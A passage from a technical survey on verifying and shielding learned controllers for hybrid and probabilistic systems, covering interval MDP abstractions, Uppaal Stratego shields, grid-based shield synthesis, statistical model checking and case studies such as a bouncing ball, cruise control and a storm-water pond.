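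| Same | 7 | 0.33 | octagons, no merging | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pole | 6 | 0.5 | rectangles, merging | 0.057 | 71 |

The first three rows concern the same controller, which never fails within 20 steps. The bound of 0.63 in the first row comes entirely from the abstraction.

The horizons are short, typically the longest that the tool could analyse within three hours. This matters for the car, because its published starting ranges allow it to start 3 metres behind another car, travelling at 32 metres per second while the other travels at 28. Even at its strongest braking, 1 metre per second per second, it would hit the other car after about 0.84 seconds. The bound of 0.031 covers this starting state, so the seven steps must end before the collision.

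The model also has no rewards. An engineer could add a range of rewards to each transition and compute the lowest expected total reward that the interval MDP allows. Together with the safety bound, this would prove a claim about both safety and reward, such as "safe with probability at least 0.93 and an expected reward of at least 9".

A trade-off curve for the interval MDP would show which combinations of risk and reward the analysis cannot rule out, and better points on it might not be achievable. This is because the choices in the abstraction of a fixed controller represent uncertainty about that controller, whereas those in an ordinary MDP are choices a controller could make.

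### Recent work on continuous random systems

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 improve these abstractions or extend them to several objectives, but mainly to build new controllers. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) addresses a weakness of bounding each cell's probability with a separate interval. Suppose the next state is in cell 1 or 2 with probability 0.5 and in cell 3 or 4 with probability 0.5, and nothing more is known. Separate intervals give each cell a probability between 0 and 0.5, so they allow cells 1 and 2 to have probability 0.5 each, even though their total must be 0.5. If those two cells are unsafe, the intervals give a risk of up to 1 when the true risk is 0.5.

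Their *set-valued MDPs* instead give a fixed probability to each group of cells and leave open which cell in the group comes next. A tool can then find a controller without solving linear programs. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) proves that repeatedly refining a set-valued abstraction produces a near-optimal controller in finite time, a guarantee that interval MDPs lack.

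*Policy Synthesis for Interval MDPs via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (2026) handles several objectives at once by steering their expected values into a set that contains their targets, without computing a Pareto curve. This method also builds a new policy. The examples are a recycling robot and an electric vehicle battery.

*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) is closer to verification. It combines limits on probabilities and expected rewards in models whose transition probabilities contain unknown parameters. Before applying any of these methods to a given neural network, an engineer would have to bound the network's actions in each abstract state, as Bacci and Parker do.

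## Learning for reward inside a set of safe actions

A *shield* is a rule that lists the actions a controller may take in each state. If every run that follows the shield is safe, then every controller that obeys it is safe, so an engineer can verify the shield and leave the learned controller unverified. This works even if the controller belongs to a class of neural networks that can simulate two-counter machines, for which reachability is undecidable.

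The control envelopes for cruise control and aircraft are rules of the same kind. Teuber and colleagues checked whether a finished network stays inside its envelope. A shield makes that check unnecessary because it either removes forbidden actions before the controller chooses or replaces a forbidden choice with an allowed one.

### The Uppaal Stratego workflow

Uppaal Stratego is a tool that builds shields and trains controllers inside them. Its models are *hybrid Markov decision processes*, in which the controller chooses an action at regular intervals. Between decisions, differential equations govern the continuous variables and the environment changes at random. Ashok and colleagues describe three steps:

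1. Drop the probabilities. The model becomes a timed game in which an opponent can choose any outcome that chance could have produced.
2. Solve the game for safety. The result is a safe strategy that may allow several actions in the same state.
3. Restore the probabilities and use reinforcement learning to reduce the expected cost, choosing only among the allowed actions.

Dropping the probabilities does not weaken the safety guarantee, because a safe strategy must keep the system safe under every possible outcome, however unlikely. The game in step 2 has no costs, so the undecidability results for weighted timed games do not apply to it. The tool reintroduces costs in step 3 and estimates them from simulated runs.

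A safety game has a single most permissive strategy. A state is *winnable* if some strategy keeps the system safe from there forever. The most permissive strategy allows an action exactly when all its possible outcomes are winnable. No safe controller takes any other action from a winnable state, because the opponent could then reach a state from which no strategy guarantees safety. An exact shield, which allows exactly the actions of the most permissive strategy, therefore excludes no safe controller, so the best controller inside it is the best safe controller. Goals such as "eventually finish the job" have no such strategy in general, because it would have to allow waiting at every step, and a controller that always waits never finishes.

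The game solver cannot handle continuous variables directly, so Ashok and colleagues restrict them to whole numbers. They then use a numerical method with guaranteed error bounds to ensure the strategy is safe for the original system, including between decisions.

### One safe controller instead of a trade-off curve

This workflow puts safety first and uses reward only to choose among safe controllers. In the pump example, suppose the controller chooses a mode every half hour and the shield enforces the energy limit of 8 units. At 1.5 hours the shield allows another half hour in fast mode, but at 2 hours it requires slow mode. A controller that learns to maximise output will therefore switch to slow mode at 2 hours, as it does under a safety-first ordering.

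The result is a single point for energy and output, (8, 6). A limit of 10 units would give (10, 7), but the engineer would have to build a new shield and train a new controller to find it. The engineer also cannot learn from the shield how much more reward the controller could earn by taking a small risk, whereas the linear programs for finite MDPs can compute the whole Pareto curve of safety probability and expected reward.

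### The bouncing ball

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses a bouncing ball as its main example. The ball starts at rest at a height of 7 to 10 metres and keeps between 85 and 97 per cent of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller decides whether to hit it. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up and is either rising, or falling at no more than 4 metres per second. The ball is dead if it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at no more than 1 metre per second.

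Uppaal Stratego trained a controller without a shield, using a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for a dead ball. The controller averages about 48 hits in 120 seconds, but it is still unsafe.

The ball's equations suggest that a penalty is a weak signal here because it arrives late. Once the ball no longer rises to 4 metres, no hit can save it, but it keeps bouncing for about 10 seconds or more before it counts as dead. The penalty therefore arrives roughly a hundred decisions after the last useful one. The controller may have to act even earlier, because a ball that falls from 5.5 metres without a hit can lose too much speed to reach 4 metres on its next bounce.

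### A grid and a safety game

To build a shield, Brorholt and colleagues divide the possible heights and velocities into a grid of small cells and solve a game on the cells:

1. Mark every cell that contains an unsafe state.
2. For each cell and action, find all the cells that the system could be in at the next decision.
3. Mark a cell if every action could lead to a marked cell. Repeat this until no more cells change.
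4. In each unmarked cell, allow the actions that lead only to unmarked cells.

The process ends because there are finitely many cells. If step 2 finds every possible next cell, the resulting shield keeps the system safe at every decision.

For example, suppose a tank's level must be at least 0 and below 4 centimetres, and each minute the controller must either raise or lower it by exactly 1 centimetre. With cells 1 centimetre wide, the shield allows only "raise" in the lowest cell, only "lower" in the highest and both actions in the two between. These are exactly the safe actions, since the controller can safely raise the level only when it is below 3 centimetres and lower it only when it is at least 1 centimetre.

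### Sampled transitions

Step 2 is the difficult one because it requires determining which states a hybrid system can reach from infinitely many starting states. For the ball, an algorithm can decide this, but it may take doubly exponential time. If the dynamics include functions such as sines, the problem becomes undecidable.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore simulate the system from evenly spaced points in each cell and record which cells it reaches. For random effects, they either sample the possible values or use the worst one, such as the greatest loss of speed at a bounce. Simulation is fast but can miss transitions, whereas an over-approximation can only add false ones. If the simulation misses a transition to a marked cell, the shield may allow a fatal action. Suppose the tank's cells are 2 centimetres wide and the tool tests only the level of 2 in the upper cell. Raising the level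 then looks safe, although the tank overflows if the level is 3.5.

They compared sampling with JuliaReach, which over-approximates the reachable states. To test the sampled shields, they used a controller that chooses at random among the allowed actions, because a trained controller might avoid danger and so fail to challenge the shield. The cell widths below apply to both height and velocity:

| Method | Cell width | Time | Result |
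|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 points per cell | 0.02 | 1 min 50 s | a test run failed |
| 4 × 4 points per cell | 0.02 | 2 min 14 s | no failure in a million runs |
| 4 × 4 points per cell | 0.01 | 19 min | no failure in a million runs |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 0.01 | 24 h 30 min | could not show that the initial state is safe |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 0.01 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

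The grids have 900,000 cells at a cell width of 0.02 and 3.6 million at 0.01. On the finer grid, sampling was about 130 times as fast as the successful JuliaReach computation, and the two shields largely agreed.

For a voltage converter, sampling two points per dimension on a grid of 310,000 cells produced a shield that passed every test. With three or four points per dimension, the tool found more transitions and classified even the initial state as unsafe on that grid. The first shield therefore existed only because sampling had missed transitions, and the tests did not reveal this. Finer grids gave a shield at every sampling density.

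Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, turned the method into an automatic tool. Coshy draws random effects from their distributions instead of sampling them systematically, so it can accept unbounded effects such as Gaussian noise. In many such models, every action has a tiny chance of an unsafe outcome. An exact game would then allow no actions, so a shield built from samples cannot approximate a hard guarantee.

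### Test runs and proofs

*Statistical model checking* simulates many independent runs and calculates confidence limits for a probability or an average. If each run fails with probability q, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. This is below 5 per cent if q is greater than about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So if no run fails, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on q is about 3/n, or 3 in a million for a million runs.

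If n runs contain no safety violation, the upper limit of Uppaal's two-sided 99 per cent confidence interval for the probability of a violation is about 5.3/n. Brorholt and colleagues report a safety probability of at least 99.9999 per cent for the ball, but a million runs without a violation support only 99.9995 per cent, the figure they give for their other models.

Even a bound of 3 failures per million runs can leave a substantial risk. A machine that operates all day completes 720 runs of 120 seconds, so a thousand machines complete 720,000 runs a day, and the bound would allow about two of those to fail.

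The test also covers only the controller it was run on. Suppose the shield allows two actions at each decision, and a failure requires 40 particular choices in a row, starting at any of a run's 1,200 decisions. A controller that chooses at random would fail in about one run in a billion, so a million test runs would almost certainly miss the failure. A learned controller might make exactly those choices in every run. By contrast, the JuliaReach shield covers every controller that obeys it and every loss of speed that the model allows. Both kinds of evidence depend on the model being accurate.

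### Shielding before and after learning

Brorholt and colleagues call it *pre-shielding* when a shield operates from the start of training, so that the controller learns which of the allowed actions works best. In what they call *post-shielding*, the controller learns without restrictions, and the shield overrides its unsafe choices only once training has finished.

The later corrections can greatly reduce the reward. Suppose the shortest route to a depot crosses a bridge that the shield forbids. A driver who trained with the shield takes a 6-kilometre detour from the start, while one who trained without it first drives 2 kilometres to the bridge and, at best, turns back and takes the detour, travelling 10 kilometres in all.

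Brorholt and colleagues measured this effect in a cruise-control task, in which a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. When a post-shield intervenes, several actions may be safe, so they compared four ways to choose among them:

| Shielding | Choice when the shield intervenes | Cost | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | not applicable | 6,912 | not applicable |
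| After learning | random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| After learning | aim for few interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| After learning | aim for low cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| After learning | the controller's own preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |

The pre-shielded controller had a 39 per cent lower cost than the post-shielded one with random choices, and optimising those choices for cost closed only a small part of the gap. Across all the tasks, unshielded controllers trained with small penalties for failure had the lowest costs but were unsafe. Larger penalties made failures rarer but did not rule them out.

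The 2025 experiments with Coshy show a similar pattern for the ball. A controller trained only to minimise hits, with no shield and no penalty, never hit the ball, which stopped bouncing in all 10,000 test runs. With a shield, a controller trained for the same objective averaged 34.6 hits in 120 seconds and had no failures in 10,000 runs, which puts the failure probability below 0.00053 with 99 per cent confidence. It also used fewer hits than the unsafe controller from 2023, which used 48, though the training set-ups differed.

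The figure of 34.6 is an average over 100 simulated runs, and the shield does not guarantee it. To guarantee at most 50 hits in every run, the shield would have to track both the number of hits so far and the time. With 51 possible counts and 1,200 decision times, the 900,000-cell grid would grow to about 55 billion cells.

### How a coarse grid reduces reward

A shield on a grid allows the same actions in every state of a cell, so it forbids an action throughout the cell if the action is dangerous anywhere in it. With cells 2 centimetres wide, the tank's shield allows only "raise" in the lower cell and only "lower" in the upper one, which leaves nothing to learn. With a single cell 4 centimetres wide, neither action is safe throughout the cell, so the shield allows neither.

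If the reward is the average level, the coarser grid lowers it from 3 to 2 centimetres for a tank that starts at 2.5 centimetres. The level can alternate between 2.5 and 3.5 under the 1-centimetre grid, but must alternate between 2.5 and 1.5 under the 2-centimetre grid.

A shield can also forbid safe actions because of the grid's outer limits. If Coshy treats leaving the grid as unsafe, the ball's shield forbids hits that would take its speed beyond the grid, even though a fast ball is in no danger of dying.

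With k variables, halving the cell width in every dimension multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵏ. In the cruise-control task, a grid of 190,000 cells was too coarse to show that the initial state is safe. Halving the cell width solved the problem but required 1.5 million cells. For an oil pump, the coarser of two grids also failed. The finer one had 1.1 million cells, and building a shield on it took more than five hours at the highest sampling density.

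*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) changes the coordinates instead of refining the grid. In one example, a point circles the centre of a square region that contains a round obstacle. The point stays the same distance from the centre, so it is safe whenever it starts outside the obstacle. But on a grid of 16 square cells, every cell contains some point that moves into a marked cell, so the process eventually marks them all. If the coordinates are the angle and the distance from the centre, a coarse grid is enough, because the distance never changes.

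A suitable coordinate for the ball is its energy per kilogram, 9.81p + v²/2, where p is the height and v the velocity. This energy changes only when the ball bounces or is hit. In three case studies, transformations made shield synthesis several orders of magnitude more efficient, and the final controllers performed slightly better. Two of the transformations relied on knowledge of the system, and a heuristic found the third.

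### Making shields and controllers smaller

Embedded devices may not have enough memory for millions of cells. Coshy merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into larger rectangular regions and stores the result as a decision tree that allows exactly the same actions as the original grid. For the ball, building the shield took 218 seconds, and reducing its 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions took another 53. For a voltage converter, Coshy reduced the shield from 136,800 cells to 571 regions.

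A tree can be smaller still if it allows fewer actions. Ashok and colleagues replace two neighbouring leaves with one that keeps only the actions both allow. If one leaf allows a car to brake or hold its speed and the other allows only braking, the new leaf allows only braking. This preserves safety because it never adds an action. The usual machine-learning rule, which gives each leaf the most common answer among its data points, could allow an action that is unsafe for a minority of them.

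For cruise control, they pruned the safe strategy this way and then trained a new controller inside it. The cost is the total distance to the car in front over the run:

| Rounds of pruning | Nodes in the controller's tree | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| 1 | 1,725 | 3,618 |
| 2 | 1,267 | 4,240 |

Two rounds halved the tree but increased the cost by about 60 per cent. A smaller strategy can also perform better. In a heating task, a mild simplification reduced the tree from 543 nodes to 497 and the cost from 2,096 to 1,989. Ashok and colleagues suggest that learning was easier because there were fewer actions to explore.

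Better tests can also shrink a tree. For cruise control, tests based on the cars' equations of motion, such as the time the front car needs to slow to its minimum speed, produced a tree with 25 nodes. Shields are harder to simplify than controllers because they can allow several actions in each state. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that trees for shields become too large to explain in practice, and proposes a hierarchy of trees instead.

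### A storm-water pond

In *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds*, Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021) used Uppaal Stratego to control a model of a pond near Aarhus, Denmark. The pond collects rainwater from a neighbourhood and releases it into a stream. It must not overflow, but a higher water level gives pollutants more chance to settle. The model covers three days with five uncertain periods of rain. Each hour, the controller chooses one of three valve settings, whereas the existing system always uses the middle one.

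The cost grows at rate 1 − w/300, where w is the level in centimetres above the permanent level and 300 is the maximum. Over three days (4,320 minutes), a cost of 2,026 therefore corresponds to an average level of about 159 centimetres. The results depend on the initial level:

| Initial level | Cost with fixed valve | Cost with learned controller | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 2,026 | 2,480 | +22% |
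| 0 cm | 2,945 | 2,409 | −18% |
| 150 cm | not reported | no strategy found | |

When the pond started at 100 centimetres, the fixed valve let it overflow in one of ten simulated runs. The learned controller avoided this by keeping the average level at about 128 centimetres, which raised the cost. When the pond started at its permanent level (0 centimetres), the controller could hold back more water and reduce the cost. These results do not show how much a utility could save by accepting, say, a 1 per cent risk of overflow.

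The evidence for safety is also weaker than the workflow suggests. Goorden and colleagues describe a separate step that computes a safe strategy, but they explain in a footnote that they built the no-overflow condition into the learning query instead, so the tool did not first solve a safety game. Ten simulated runs without an overflow give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 26 per cent on the failure probability. The failure to find a strategy from 150 centimetres may be a useful warning, but it does not prove that no safe strategy exists.

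### Rigorous shields and unknown dynamics

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is another way to find the states from which a controller can stay safe. It solves a partial differential equation, usually on a grid, to find the worst outcome from each state under the best control. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies this approach to systems with both continuous motion and jumps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) notes that such methods give strong guarantees, but that the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

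That paper instead develops a shield for continuous systems with unknown dynamics. The method learns the dynamics with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and a backup controller takes over when necessary. If the engineer supplies the backup controller and an initial invariant set, and the dynamics are smooth, the system stays safe with high probability during and after learning.

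For finite probabilistic models, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a Python tool that computes shields with formal guarantees. These guarantees depend on knowing the relevant transition probabilities, which designers often have to estimate from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows experimentally that shields based on single estimates can violate safety, and develops shields that remain valid despite statistical error. For example, if an action causes an accident with probability 1 in 100, there is more than a one-in-three chance that 100 trials will include no accidents. A shield that used the resulting estimate of 0 would treat the action as safe.
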